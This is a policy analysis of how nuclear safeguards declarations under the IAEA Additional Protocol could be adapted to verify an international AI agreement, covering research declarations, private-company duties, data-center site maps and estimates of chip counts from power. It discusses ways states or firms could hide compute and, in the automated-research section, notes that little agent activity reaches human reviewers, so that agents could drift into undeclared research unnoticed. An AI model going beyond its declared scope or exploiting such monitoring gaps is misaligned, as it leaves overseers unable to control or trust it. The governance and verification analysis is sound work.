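The AI item would exclude theoretical and basic research, the use of existing methods for a particular purpose such as medical diagnosis, studies of AI's social and environmental effects, and routine maintenance. Article 2.a.(i) can omit work with nuclear material because another agreement covers that work. An AI agreement that already required reports on large training runs could likewise limit this item to research below the reporting threshold. Without such reports, the item would have to cover research at every scale.

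Here are the two questions applied to seven invented projects:

| Project | Direct application? | Listed area? | Declare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An optimizer that trains models with 20 percent less compute | Yes | Training algorithms | Yes |
| An interpretability study of how a finished model stores facts | No | None | No |
| A method of training one model in five distant data centers | Yes | Training across sites | Yes |
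| A mathematics paper on how quickly a class of optimizers converges | No | None | No |
| An AI agent that runs thousands of small experiments to find better training data | Yes | Training data; automated research | Yes |
| A standard image model adapted to find tumours in scans | Yes | None | No |
| An accelerator that needs half the power | Yes | Accelerator design | Yes |

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The first case is easy because companies want a better optimizer to train models more cheaply. Training across sites is also an easy case, and it would make other declarations less reliable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that it could combine several installations of perhaps 5,000 chips each into one large run. Inspectors might then have to monitor fairly small data centers.

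The interpretability study, which examines how a model works internally, is harder to classify. It is basic research if its only purpose is understanding, but if the team plans to use the findings to choose better training data, it resembles the chemist's work on reaction rates and the state should declare it. The mathematics paper would also become declarable if a company commissioned the proof for use in designing an optimizer.

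Declaration rules may also need to treat a mathematical result differently from the system that found it. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 2026 by running about 10,000 coordinated AI agents for 88 hours. The proof would not be declarable, but developing the software that coordinated the agents would be if that software could also manage AI experiments, as it probably could.

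Some AI safety research would have to be declared. Training a model to follow instructions reliably is part of making a usable product, so it is comparable to designing a reactor's cooling system. A study of how chatbots affect teenagers is more like research on the health effects of low doses of radiation, which the Protocol does not require states to declare. AI safety researchers may dislike seeing their projects on the same list as faster training methods, but a declaration does not restrict the work.

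### Research restrictions in a 2025 draft agreement

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until it is safe to do so.

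These limits would weaken if research continued. On past trends, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would then fall below the monitoring threshold after *n* years, where:

10^24 ÷ 3^*n* = 10^22, so *n* ≈ 4.2

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute than today's methods.

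Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research on training methods that would greatly increase the capability of general-purpose systems or reduce their cost, distributed training that could escape monitoring, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. It explicitly permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as that research does not advance general capabilities. An international technical body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments would have to monitor and open to review, and "prohibited" work, which they would have to prevent and could not fund, host, teach or publish. The body could redraw these boundaries as the field changed, whereas the Protocol's text fixes the seven nuclear areas.

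Article IX would verify the ban mainly by monitoring and interviewing people. Each country would set up or empower an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, with the home government watching for misconduct, and could place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The technical body could also track where people with relevant experience work. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Broader monitoring could involve far more people, since about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences and the most relevant hardware companies employ about a million.

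Inspectors would also examine the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows. An unfamiliar algorithm in one of them would be evidence of forbidden research somewhere, much as a uranium particle is evidence of undeclared enrichment. This check would also be useful under a declaration system, where inspectors could compare the algorithm with the declared projects.

The draft calls restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but considers them necessary in this case. It acknowledges that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement. A duty to declare research would require much less of governments, and could show whether the categories work before anyone used them to prohibit research.

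### Three objections

Basic and applied research are harder to separate in machine learning than in nuclear engineering. Using knowledge of reaction rates to produce plutonium takes a plant and years of work, whereas an AI company can try a published idea in its next training run. The Transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation, so an exemption for research on particular applications might have covered the most influential project of its decade. Scher (2026) surveys 28 possible verification methods in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* and considers it inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to. Some important ideas also bring different benefits at small and large scale, so early results can mislead even the people who obtain them.

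The IAEA avoids part of this problem by asking about a project's present purpose instead of asking for a prediction. If the purpose changes, the state can add the project to its next update. Mistakes also do little harm, since a state that declares too much has only filled in an unnecessary form. Under the MIRI draft, a mistake could end a harmless project or allow a dangerous one. The test is probably good enough for declarations but not for a ban.

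Companies have a different worry, that the descriptions will give away their secrets. The oven entry could safely omit the temperatures, but an algorithmic secret may fit in a single sentence. Scher notes that such small pieces of knowledge are hard to secure. An entry could describe the goal and leave out the method, for example "reduce the compute needed for pretraining by changing the optimizer". Automated review could then check the code against the entry and report to inspectors only whether the two match. Scher also suggests a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code for later audit. The ledger need hold only digital fingerprints of the files, which do not reveal the contents but would no longer match if someone altered the files.

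Governments may not need to know which company some information came from. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals, on matters such as how companies divide their compute. Totals would protect companies better than project entries, but inspectors could not use them to choose a laboratory to visit. Companies will have to give up some secrecy if the entries are to be specific enough to check.

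The most serious difficulty is that a country could leave research out of its declaration. Eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 in 2025, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. An AI experiment also leaves nothing like the microscopic particles that inspectors collect near an enrichment plant. However, to benefit from a secret discovery, the country would usually have to test it at a larger scale and then use it to train a large model. Inspectors who monitor large data centers would have a chance to notice the new method. Experiments are also growing. Barnett found that the amount of hardware used to develop new pretraining methods roughly doubled each year, and on that trend the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

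Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective way to find covert projects. The duty to declare can also reveal past work, because it makes a government question its own laboratories, as South Korea did before disclosing past enrichment experiments in 2004. None of this would reliably expose a state that had a secret data center large enough for both the experiments and the final training. Scher regards that as the hardest problem, and it gets worse as AI systems take over research, because a covert project would then need chips but few human experts, leaving fewer people who could report it.

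### Thousands of experiments, one project

Ruritania's research declaration has five entries, and a leading AI company's would probably have many more. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work in mid-August and 5.7 by November.

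None of these figures counts projects. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and the total includes agents that other agents started. The August figure means 24.8 agent-hours for each human workday, which could come from 25 agents working on one question or from 25 unrelated tasks.

The IAEA's examples suggest that the research objective is a more useful unit, however many experiments it involves. Ruritania's study of laser enrichment has two entries under one project number. The feasibility study and the economic study have different objectives, and the first takes place in the Advanced Projects Agency's laboratory, the second at its headquarters. When a project on reactor software needs extra measurements, Ruritania reports the side study within the existing entry. An AI agent that tries 5,000 mixtures of training data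 for one approved goal would therefore need one entry. It would need a second if it also began redesigning the model's architecture.

This works as long as people set the objectives, and they mostly still do. Pistillo and colleagues describe a recent Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction. A conventional entry could easily describe that project. AI "led" 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Here "led" means that agents completed most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the results.

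An average like this could mean that agents lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in a quarter of the projects. In the second case, AI would already be leading some lines of research from start to finish. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. A declaration could include this flag and show who leads each of the four stages that Chan and colleagues distinguish: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

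OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher that can set its own research questions by March 2028. Once agents choose their own objectives, a new project could begin and end within a day, and a yearly list of projects would be out of date before anyone read it. A company might then have to declare compute budgets instead of projects. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring how much compute agents can use for experiments at their own discretion. An entry could give that amount, the permitted areas of research and the person responsible. Agents could also automatically register each new objective before starting work, a version of the pre-registration that Scher proposes for controlled research.

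Agents' work is in some ways easier to check than people's, because agents leave detailed logs and constantly monitoring software raises fewer objections than constantly monitoring employees. But companies leave most of that monitoring to other AI systems, and Pistillo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01 percent of agents' activity reaches human safety reviewers. An agent could drift into undeclared research without any manager noticing, and the company would then unknowingly submit a false declaration. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting deliberate flaws in agents' work to measure how many the reviewers miss. A company could similarly test its declarations by planting a few experiments that belong to no declared project and counting how many its monitors find.

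## Best-effort declarations of private activity

A company can check its own records for undeclared research, but the state makes the declaration and may have no right to see what a private company is working on. The Additional Protocol allows for this. A state "shall provide" the information listed in Article 2.a, but it need only "make every reasonable effort to provide" the information in Article 2.b, which covers private research in a few areas and activities at places that may serve a nuclear site.

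The difference matters when an entry is missing. Suppose inspectors learn of an undeclared centrifuge study. If a government laboratory did the work, the state has broken the Protocol, even if an official forgot to declare it. For a private company's work, the state is in breach only if it did not try hard enough to find out about it.

### Private research

Article 2.b.(i) covers research that uses no nuclear material and has no link to the state. It applies only to enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of certain radioactive waste, while the firm duty covers seven areas. All three can bring a state closer to material for a bomb. A state need not report private research on reactors, fuel fabrication or conversion, so a company could design a reactor well suited to making plutonium without its government having to report the study.

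Two laser projects in the IAEA's Ruritania example show which research falls under the firm duty and which falls under the best-effort duty in Article 2.b.(i). The Advanced Projects Agency's study of laser enrichment is privately funded, but Ruritania lists it under the firm duty because the work takes place in a government laboratory. In the same town, a company called Central Laser Research is developing lasers for a different enrichment method. Ruritania lists this project under Article 2.b.(i) because the company has no link to the government. The two entries contain almost the same details and are due on the same day. If the company switched to reactor software, Ruritania would no longer list its work.

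### Places that may serve a site

Article 2.b.(ii) applies only when the IAEA asks for information. A state draws the boundary of each nuclear site, and it could leave out a building that depends on the site's staff, equipment or services. The IAEA can therefore name a location outside the boundary that it thinks "might be functionally related" to the site. The state must then make every reasonable effort to say what happens there and who is responsible.

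In the guidelines' example, Ruritania takes 34 days to answer a request about three locations. The first is the machine-tool factory near its research centre. The second is a pair of warehouses on a railway siding, where the state railway stores heavy transport casks. The third, 7.8 kilometres from a different site, is a factory that makes corrosion-resistant steel vessels for the chemical industry. Each business is ordinary, but a secret nuclear programme could use its products or services. The answer does not change the site boundary. If doubts remain, the IAEA can use the answer to plan a visit.

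Ruritania only has to make its best effort to describe the warehouses, even though the state owns them, because the duty for this item depends on location rather than ownership.

### Why negotiators settled for effort

The May 1996 draft required states to report private research in the three sensitive areas, just as it required them to report their own. Japan told the IAEA Board in June that governments usually could not get this information from companies and could not guarantee that it was correct. Germany wanted states to be required only to make an effort to report private work, and only when the IAEA asked. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the United States and most other speakers opposed relaxing the requirement for private research that October, but the committee's chairman relaxed it in his next draft, and nobody objected in January 1997.

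The main reasons for requiring only best efforts were constitutional. Governments already regulated nuclear material closely, so they could demand reports about it. They had no similar authority over a company that made lasers or modelled chemical reactions. Industrial safety rules might apply to the company, but the committee accepted Germany's argument that these rules gave a government too little authority to collect research details. A strict duty would have required many states to extend their control over private industry considerably.

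Germany and Belgium first proposed making the whole declaration subject to national law. The Secretariat replied that this would let each state nullify the Protocol through legislation. Canada pointed out that the phrase "every reasonable effort" made any mention of constitutions unnecessary. The committee rejected the broader exemptions and kept only a reference to "the rights of individuals" in the preamble. By January 1997, Germany was telling Algeria that most countries would have to adapt their laws to the Protocol rather than the reverse.

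Commercial secrecy seems to have affected how much detail states must declare more than whether they must provide the information or only try to. Under the protocol's preamble, the IAEA must take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets. Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, wrote in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) that states had wanted to balance stronger safeguards against undue interference with legitimate work, and that the declarations were therefore general.

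The Protocol does not define "reasonable effort". Mexico warned that the phrase was imprecise and could create loopholes. The United Kingdom wanted it understood as a serious obligation, and the chairman kept the phrase on the understanding that it meant "a very serious effort". Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from the record that a state cannot use its present or future laws as a reason to withhold information, and that it must pass whatever laws it needs. On that reading, a government that wrote to Central Laser Research once and accepted a refusal would not have complied, while one that passed a reporting law, publicised it and was then deceived by the company probably would have. Many governments would fall between these two cases.

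### Britain's notification law

In Britain, *The Nuclear Safeguards (Notification) Regulations 2004* require anyone who does private research in the three sensitive areas to notify the government by 15 January of the following year. The regulations took effect five days after the country's first Additional Protocol did. Because Britain is a nuclear-armed state, its protocol is narrower than the model, and the rule applies only to research that involves or is relevant to a state without nuclear weapons.

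The notice gives only a name, an address, each activity and each place where the work happens. Reportable activities include computer and paper studies. The sender has 14 days to report any change. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now receives the notices, then writes to ask for the details that the IAEA needs. This leaves four months before the annual declaration is due on 15 May. ONR's *Additional protocol with the IAEA* explains that the government probably knows some of the people who hold relevant information but may be unaware of others, and that the regulations oblige them to come forward.

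The *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000* provides the enforcement powers. ONR can order anyone to supply information that it reasonably believes the declaration requires, and a promise of secrecy is no excuse for refusing. The Act also lets people volunteer such information despite a duty of confidentiality, so an employee who had signed a non-disclosure agreement could lawfully report an undeclared project. Managers are personally liable for an offence if they agreed to it or their neglect led to it.

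Someone who knowingly or recklessly gives false information can go to prison for two years, but someone who never sends a notice faces only a fine. A company with something to hide therefore risks less by staying silent than by lying, even though its silence leaves the declaration incomplete.

British companies thus have a binding duty, while Britain itself is still only required to make an effort. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2018), the text now in force, keeps the phrase "every reasonable effort" for private research and drops the item on places near a site. A company that evaded the regulations would commit an offence, but Britain would probably not have broken its agreement with the IAEA.

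### Three AI developers

If an AI agreement copied this structure, states would have a firm duty to declare research they had a link to in all seven of the areas proposed earlier. For private research, they would have a best-effort duty in only three areas: training algorithms, training across separate sites, and AI systems that carry out research. Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented companies based in Ruritania. Only Alder has government contracts. Cedar trains its models on rented machines in Uratopia, a neighbouring state.

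| Project | Duty | Who declares |
|---|---|---|
| Alder: an optimizer partly paid for by the science ministry | Firm | Ruritania |
| Alder: an optimizer paid for by Alder alone | Best effort | Ruritania |
| Alder: an existing model adapted to plan army supplies | None | Nobody |
| Birch: AI agents that design and run experiments | Best effort | Ruritania |
| Birch: a new model architecture | None | Nobody |
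| Cedar: an optimizer designed at home and tested abroad | Best effort | Ruritania for the office, Uratopia for the data center |

Alder's contracts do not bring the whole company under the firm duty, because the Protocol's wording applies to research activities and not to the organisations that perform them. Alder could therefore avoid the duty for a sensitive project by moving it to its private budget. A project comes under the firm duty even if the government funds only part of it. Ruritania's nuclear declaration, for example, lists a reactor software project under that duty although private utilities sponsor it together with a ministry. If Alder tested its self-funded optimizer on a government supercomputer, that project would probably come under the firm duty too, like the laser study in the government laboratory. The case is harder when a ministry only buys access to Alder's finished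 model, because its money helps pay for research but not for any particular project.

Birch's case depends on what the government authorises. An October 1996 draft covered research that the state "authorized", but the final text uses "specifically authorized", so general business regulation would not be enough. If Ruritania had to approve each large training run, it would have a firm duty to declare the research in those runs. If it approved models only before their release, Birch could argue that the state had authorised the release and not the earlier research.

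Birch's new architecture would go unreported because the research is private and falls outside the three sensitive areas. The Transformer, also a new architecture, came from researchers at Google, a private company. Negotiators who shortened the list for private research would therefore need to be much surer about which areas mattered than the nuclear negotiators were.

Which state must report Cedar's work depends on where the work is done. The firm duty applies to state-linked research "carried out anywhere", and Ruritania's nuclear declaration includes its part in a waste study in Uratopia. The duty for private research covers only work on a state's own territory. Ruritania would have to make an effort to report what Cedar's engineers do in their office, and Uratopia would have to do the same for the tests run there. But Uratopia's government may know only that a local data center has a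 foreign customer, and the data center's owner may not know what the customer is computing. If Uratopia had not joined the agreement, nobody would have to report the tests.

A version of Article 2.b.(ii) could help with rented or scattered machines, because the Protocol sets no maximum distance between a site and a place that may serve it. For AI, a fast private cable could be better evidence that two places are related than a shared fence, and a verification body could ask what activity takes place at the other end of the cable.

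### Whether effort is enough for AI

Companies do most of the leading AI research, so Birch is closer to the typical case than Alder. If states had only to make an effort to declare research at companies like Birch, the exception would cover more of the important work than the rule. The exception would also reward governments for staying ignorant, since a state could shrink its firm duty to declare by declining to fund or license research. And it would weaken one of the main advantages of wide declarations, that an omission is itself a violation, because inspectors who found an undeclared experiment at Birch would still have to show that Ruritania had not tried to learn of it.

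Part of this objection can be answered, because under Article 2.b private ownership weakens the duty only for research. Ruritania has a firm duty to report the output of Rotating Machines Inc., a private company that makes centrifuge parts there. The same applies to private buildings on a nuclear site and to private exports. An AI agreement with this structure could impose a firm duty to declare every large campus, accelerator factory and chip export, even if companies owned them all. The leading developers are also few and well known, so a government that overlooked one could hardly claim to have made a serious effort. It might honestly miss a group with eight chips in a rented office, but a firm duty would not help it find the group.

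So the objection is weak for hardware but strong for research. One remedy is to define state involvement more broadly, by treating research as authorised whenever the developer needs a permit specific to AI, such as a licence to operate a large cluster of accelerators. That would bring Birch under the firm duty, but only in countries that issue such permits, and a government could avoid the duty by abolishing them. To cover every country that joins, the agreement would have to require licences above some level of compute, and many governments that would accept a reporting duty might refuse a licensing system. Counting every tax credit as state funding would make the definition too broad, since it could then cover almost any company.

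Another remedy is to make each state responsible for declaring all AI research in its jurisdiction, whoever pays for it. The Protocol's draft of May 1996 came close to this for the three sensitive areas. Such a rule would end arguments about Alder's budgets, but it would revive Japan's objection that a government cannot vouch for what companies tell it. A threshold would make the rule more reasonable. The state would have to declare research by developers that use more than, for example, 1,000 H100-equivalents, and would have to make its best effort to declare the rest. For Cedar, both the company's home state and the state where the chips are should count as having jurisdiction. Their reports would overlap, and the verification body could compare them, as the IAEA compares reports from exporters and importers.

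Negotiators could also keep the best-effort clause and require every state to pass a notification law like Britain's, with penalties for failing to notify at least as heavy as those for giving false information. Each state would have a firm duty to enact and enforce the law, but would not be in breach if a company deceived it. The verification body could read the law and ask how many companies had sent notices. This is probably the easiest version for governments to accept, and they could combine it with a firm duty for the largest developers.

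Companies would scrutinise what their own government could do with the information. The British Act makes unauthorised disclosure a crime, but it protects information about a business only while that business continues, and it allows disclosure "with a view to ensuring the security of the United Kingdom". A laser company might accept the security exception, but an AI developer whose training methods interest its own defence ministry would want a much narrower one.

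## Describing sites and buildings

Buildings are easier to check than research because they stay in one place and satellites can photograph them. Under Article 2.a.(iii) of the Additional Protocol, a state describes every building on each of its nuclear sites, including its size, its use and, if not obvious from the use, its main contents. An attached map shows the site's exact boundary, all the structures, and any roads, railways and rivers. The IAEA also asks for the coordinates of at least one point so that its analysts can match the map with satellite images.

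Ruritania's declaration for its national research center has 26 entries, including a cafeteria, a visitor center and four security gates. Because the list has to be complete, inspectors can treat any missing structure as an error without first showing that nuclear activity takes place inside it.

Site descriptions are meant to ensure that no secret activity uses the staff, equipment and services of a declared plant, as happened at Tuwaitha in Iraq. A declared AI campus could offer similar cover, because it already has the large power supply, cooling, fast network connections and technicians that a hidden hall of accelerators would need.

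### Drawing the boundary

The state decides where a site ends, and it has a reason to draw the line tightly because inspectors have weaker access rights outside a site.

The definition of a site limits this freedom. A site must include nearby installations that provide or use "essential services", such as waste treatment plants and hot cells, which are shielded rooms where operators handle highly radioactive material by remote control. Under the guidelines, a training center or computing service just outside the fence also belongs to the site if the nuclear work depends on it, whoever owns it. Ordinary utilities, such as a sewage works, are included only if they stand alongside the plant.

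The site of a closed-down facility, where operations have stopped and the nuclear material has gone, still counts as a site until the state declares that it has decommissioned the facility and the IAEA agrees. Otherwise a state could declare a plant closed, keep its hot cells in working order and stop describing the buildings.

The guidelines recommend that a state explain any boundary that looks "idiosyncratic", for example because it bends around one building. Ruritania explains why the new boundary of its research center leaves out three buildings, B-1, B-2 and B-3, that used to lie inside it. Scientists in these buildings studied how to extract uranium from very poor ores until it became clear that recovering the uranium would cost more than it was worth. The buildings now belong to two private companies, one working on solid-state physics and the other on bioengineering. Ruritania's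 map still shows the old boundary as a dotted line. In an attached note, which is formally not part of the declaration, Ruritania gives the history and says that the owners will meet the IAEA but consider their work highly proprietary.

The sale alone does not justify the new boundary, which is supposed to depend on whether the buildings still serve the nuclear work or rely on it, regardless of who owns them. A state with something to hide could sell a laboratory to a friendly company and write the same note. Inspectors can still learn from the note where the boundary moved and what the buildings once contained, and they can then ask about activities there under the best-effort rule for places near a site.

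An AI company could try the same thing by selling one of its data halls to a subsidiary. Under the nuclear rules, the hall would still be part of the site if it shared the campus's cooling plant or network building. Negotiators would probably have to treat electricity more strictly than the IAEA does, because a power station built to supply one campus shows how many accelerators that campus can run, while a substation several kilometres from a reactor is an ordinary utility.

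### A specimen campus

Suppose that Birch, the invented AI developer, owns a campus at Lowmarsh in Ruritania and is its only user. Its entry, as of 1 October 2026, might look like this:

| Building | Size | Use and contents | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1, data hall | One floor, 22,000 m² | 40,000 Nvidia B300 accelerators, for training and running models | 100 MW for computing |
| H-2, data hall | One floor, 22,000 m² | 20,000 B300s; eastern half empty | 100 MW for computing |
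| H-3, data hall | One floor, 22,000 m² | Under construction; roof finished, no accelerators | None yet; designed for 100 MW |
| Substation | Yard, 6,000 m² | Grid connection for H-1 and H-2 | 240 MW |
| Gas turbines | Yard, 8,000 m² | On-site generation for H-3; not yet running | 120 MW |
| Cooling plant | One floor, 5,000 m² | Chillers for H-1 and H-2 | Removes 220 MW of heat |
| Network building | One floor, 500 m² | Public internet; private fibre to Birch's Highfield campus, 180 km away | 200 terabits per second on the private link |
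| Offices | Two floors, 3,000 m² | Operations staff; control room (managed access) | None |

Article 2.a.(iii) would require only the second and third columns, and Birch could arguably satisfy it by writing "servers" for the contents of each hall. An AI agreement would have to name the fields it needs. The most useful are power capacity, the type and number of accelerators, links to other campuses, and the companies that use the machines. Floor area is much less informative, because rooms of the same size can hold racks that draw very different amounts of power.

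Inspectors can also check the entries against one another. The turbines are supposed to be idle until H-3 opens, so if a thermal image showed hot exhaust in October, inspectors could ask where the electricity was going. If Birch installed far more chillers than two halls need, they could ask what the extra ones were cooling.

### From megawatts to accelerators

Inspectors might be able to estimate the number of accelerators from the power capacity alone. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, does this for data centers whose contents are unknown. Its method, set out in its *Methodology*, starts with IT power, the power available to the computing equipment. The rest of a data center's electricity goes mostly to cooling. The ratio of total power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness (PUE).

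IT power = total power ÷ PUE

accelerators = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

For the two finished halls at Lowmarsh, the assumptions are:

- The substation supplies 240 MW, and the halls can use all of it.
- The PUE at full load is 1.2, Epoch AI's default for the largest cloud companies. For other operators it assumes 1.4.
- Every accelerator is a B300 with a rated power of 1,400 watts. The B300 already brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.
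- The overhead is 1.74, which covers the other parts of the servers, the network and storage. Epoch AI derives this figure from the specifications of an earlier Nvidia system, so it is only approximate for the B300.
- The halls are full and contain no ordinary cloud servers.

The IT power is then 200 MW, and the number of accelerators is:

200,000,000 ÷ (1,400 × 1.74) ≈ 82,000

Epoch AI compares chips at 8-bit precision, at which an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, twice the 16-bit figure used in the earlier examples. A B300 performs about 5 × 10^15, so 82,000 of them equal about 207,000 H100s. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

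| Assumption | IT power for AI | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All B300s, PUE 1.2 | 200 MW | 82,000 | 207,000 |
| All B300s, PUE 1.4 | 171 MW | 70,000 | 178,000 |
| All H100s | 200 MW | 164,000 | 164,000 |
| B300s, with half the power for ordinary servers | 100 MW | 41,000 | 104,000 |
| Huawei Ascend chips | 200 MW | Depends on the mix | 95,000 |

The last row uses the ratio in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power but only 81,000 H100-equivalents. The type of chip alone can therefore more than halve the estimate, and the true figure would be zero if the halls contained only web servers.

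The range widens if analysts must also estimate the power from satellite images. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. If 200 MW were such an estimate, the campus could have from about 68,000 H100-equivalents (143 MW of Ascend chips) to about 290,000 (280 MW of B300s).

Birch declares 60,000 accelerators in halls with enough power for about 82,000. The empty half of H-2 would account for about 20,500 of the difference, and the other 1,500 are well within the estimate's margin of error. But 10,000 hidden B300s could also fit within that margin, enough to complete the 90-day training run from the earlier example in about 36 days. The power check would catch a campus that declared only a quarter of its accelerators. To find a smaller omission, inspectors would have to count the chips, or at least open enough racks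 to confirm their type.

### Operating data by agreement

Power capacity limits the number of accelerators, and records of actual use can help establish a minimum. Under Article 2.a.(ii) of the Protocol, which covers such records, the IAEA can ask for operating information from places that use nuclear material if it expects the information to make inspections more effective or efficient. The IAEA needs the state's agreement on the contents, format and timing, and either side may propose an arrangement.

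The guidelines suggest providing information on crane movements, transfers of empty casks for used fuel, production of reactor fuel and maintenance schedules. For example, if a surveillance camera at a reactor records a crane lifting a cask at night and the operator's log lists an empty cask for that hour, an analyst can compare the two without travelling to the plant. Information sent in advance also makes short-notice inspections more useful, since inspectors arrive knowing what they should find. The IAEA may also need fewer inspections, which benefits the state.

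At Lowmarsh, the obvious choice would be hourly power readings for each hall. Birch's 60,000 B300s, with their servers and network, should draw at most about 146 MW. If the meters showed 180 MW for a week, the halls would have to contain something else, perhaps another 14,000 B300s. Low readings would prove much less about what the halls contain, because large AI sites typically draw only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average due to idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*.

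Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, warn that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations. This is probably true of grid readings, which combine the energy use of everything on a campus. Separate meters in each hall would show more, but only if inspectors could be sure that no cable bypassed the meters.

An AI verification body would have good reason to make the power readings compulsory, at least for the largest campuses, because it would have no older system of regular inspections to fall back on if a state refused to provide them.

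### Shared buildings, linked campuses and unfinished halls

Lowmarsh is a convenient example because one company owns the buildings, the machines and the work. In a colocation building, the landlord sells space, power and cooling to tenants who install their own servers. Suppose Birch rents 6 MW of IT power in a building with eleven other tenants. The IAEA allows a site to be as small as a few rooms, for instance in a hospital that uses depleted uranium as radiation shielding. Birch's rooms could likewise be a site.

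Birch would declare its accelerators, and the landlord would declare the building and the power sold to each tenant. Because 6 MW can support about 2,500 B300s, it would prompt a question if Birch declared only 1,000. Splitting the declarations would work better than making the landlord report everything, as the European Union does. The Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data-center operators, reports that the duty to collect equipment and traffic data from tenants "has proved to be unworkable". Any reporting threshold should apply to a tenant's total across all buildings, or Birch could rent 6 MW from each of ten landlords and declare nothing.

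Training runs can also cross site boundaries. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes Google training across several buildings and campuses around Omaha and Columbus. The IAEA accepts that one site may consist of separate areas, so Birch could in principle declare Lowmarsh and Highfield together, but a map that included 180 kilometres of countryside would be little use to an inspector. Two declarations would be simpler, each naming the other campus and the capacity of the cable between them. Any limit on computing power would then apply to the combined total.

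Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than data centers, partly because of such links. They also suggest restricting the connections. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only enough external capacity to send and receive text, so it could not take part efficiently in a larger training run. Inspectors could check this limit against the equipment in a network building. Declared cable capacity would become a weaker guide to whether campuses could train together if developers found ways to do so while exchanging much less data.

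The unfinished hall, H-3, belongs in the site declaration because the structure is standing, while its intended contents belong in the state's ten-year plan. The IAEA's examples include a similar case at a Ruritanian power station, where one building has space for the turbines of a second reactor that does not yet exist.

Timing is the harder problem, because operators fill halls in stages over months. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, capacity would grow almost fivefold during the Protocol's maximum reporting delay of about 16 months. Birch should instead have to give notice when it finishes the roof, connects the power and installs the first accelerators. Satellite images could show when the roof is finished, and the grid operator's records could often show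 when the power is connected.

If Birch moved the accelerators out of H-1 but left the power and cooling in place, it could refill the hall quickly. Under the rule for closed-down nuclear facilities, which fits this case well, Ruritania would keep declaring H-1 until Birch had dismantled those systems and the verification body had agreed.

### European energy reports

The European Union already collects yearly reports on individual data centers to inform energy policy. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report if their installed computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts. On the assumptions used for Lowmarsh, that is enough for only about 205 B300s. The deadline is 15 May, which happens to be the same as the Protocol's.

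Operators report the owner, location, floor area, installed IT power, energy use, water use and network bandwidth. An AI inspector could divide the computing equipment's annual energy use by the number of hours in the year to get its average power draw, and high bandwidth may point to a link with another campus. However, operators do not report where the cables lead. The reports also have no field for accelerators, because server capacity is measured with a benchmark designed for ordinary processors. The Uptime Institute wants separate measures for servers with and without accelerators.

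Under the EU scheme, each operator on a shared campus reports separately, and nobody has to describe the campus as a whole. Buildings that are not data centers do not appear in the reports. The scheme would therefore not reveal an undeclared hall the way a complete site map could. The Commission and the country concerned can see the individual reports but must keep them confidential, and the public sees only national and EU totals.

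About 770 facilities have reported, roughly 36 percent of those eligible, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The Green Web Foundation says in *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* that it knows of no consequences for facilities that did not report. A state that relied on such a scheme for its AI declaration would have a very incomplete list, even if no operator had tried to hide anything.

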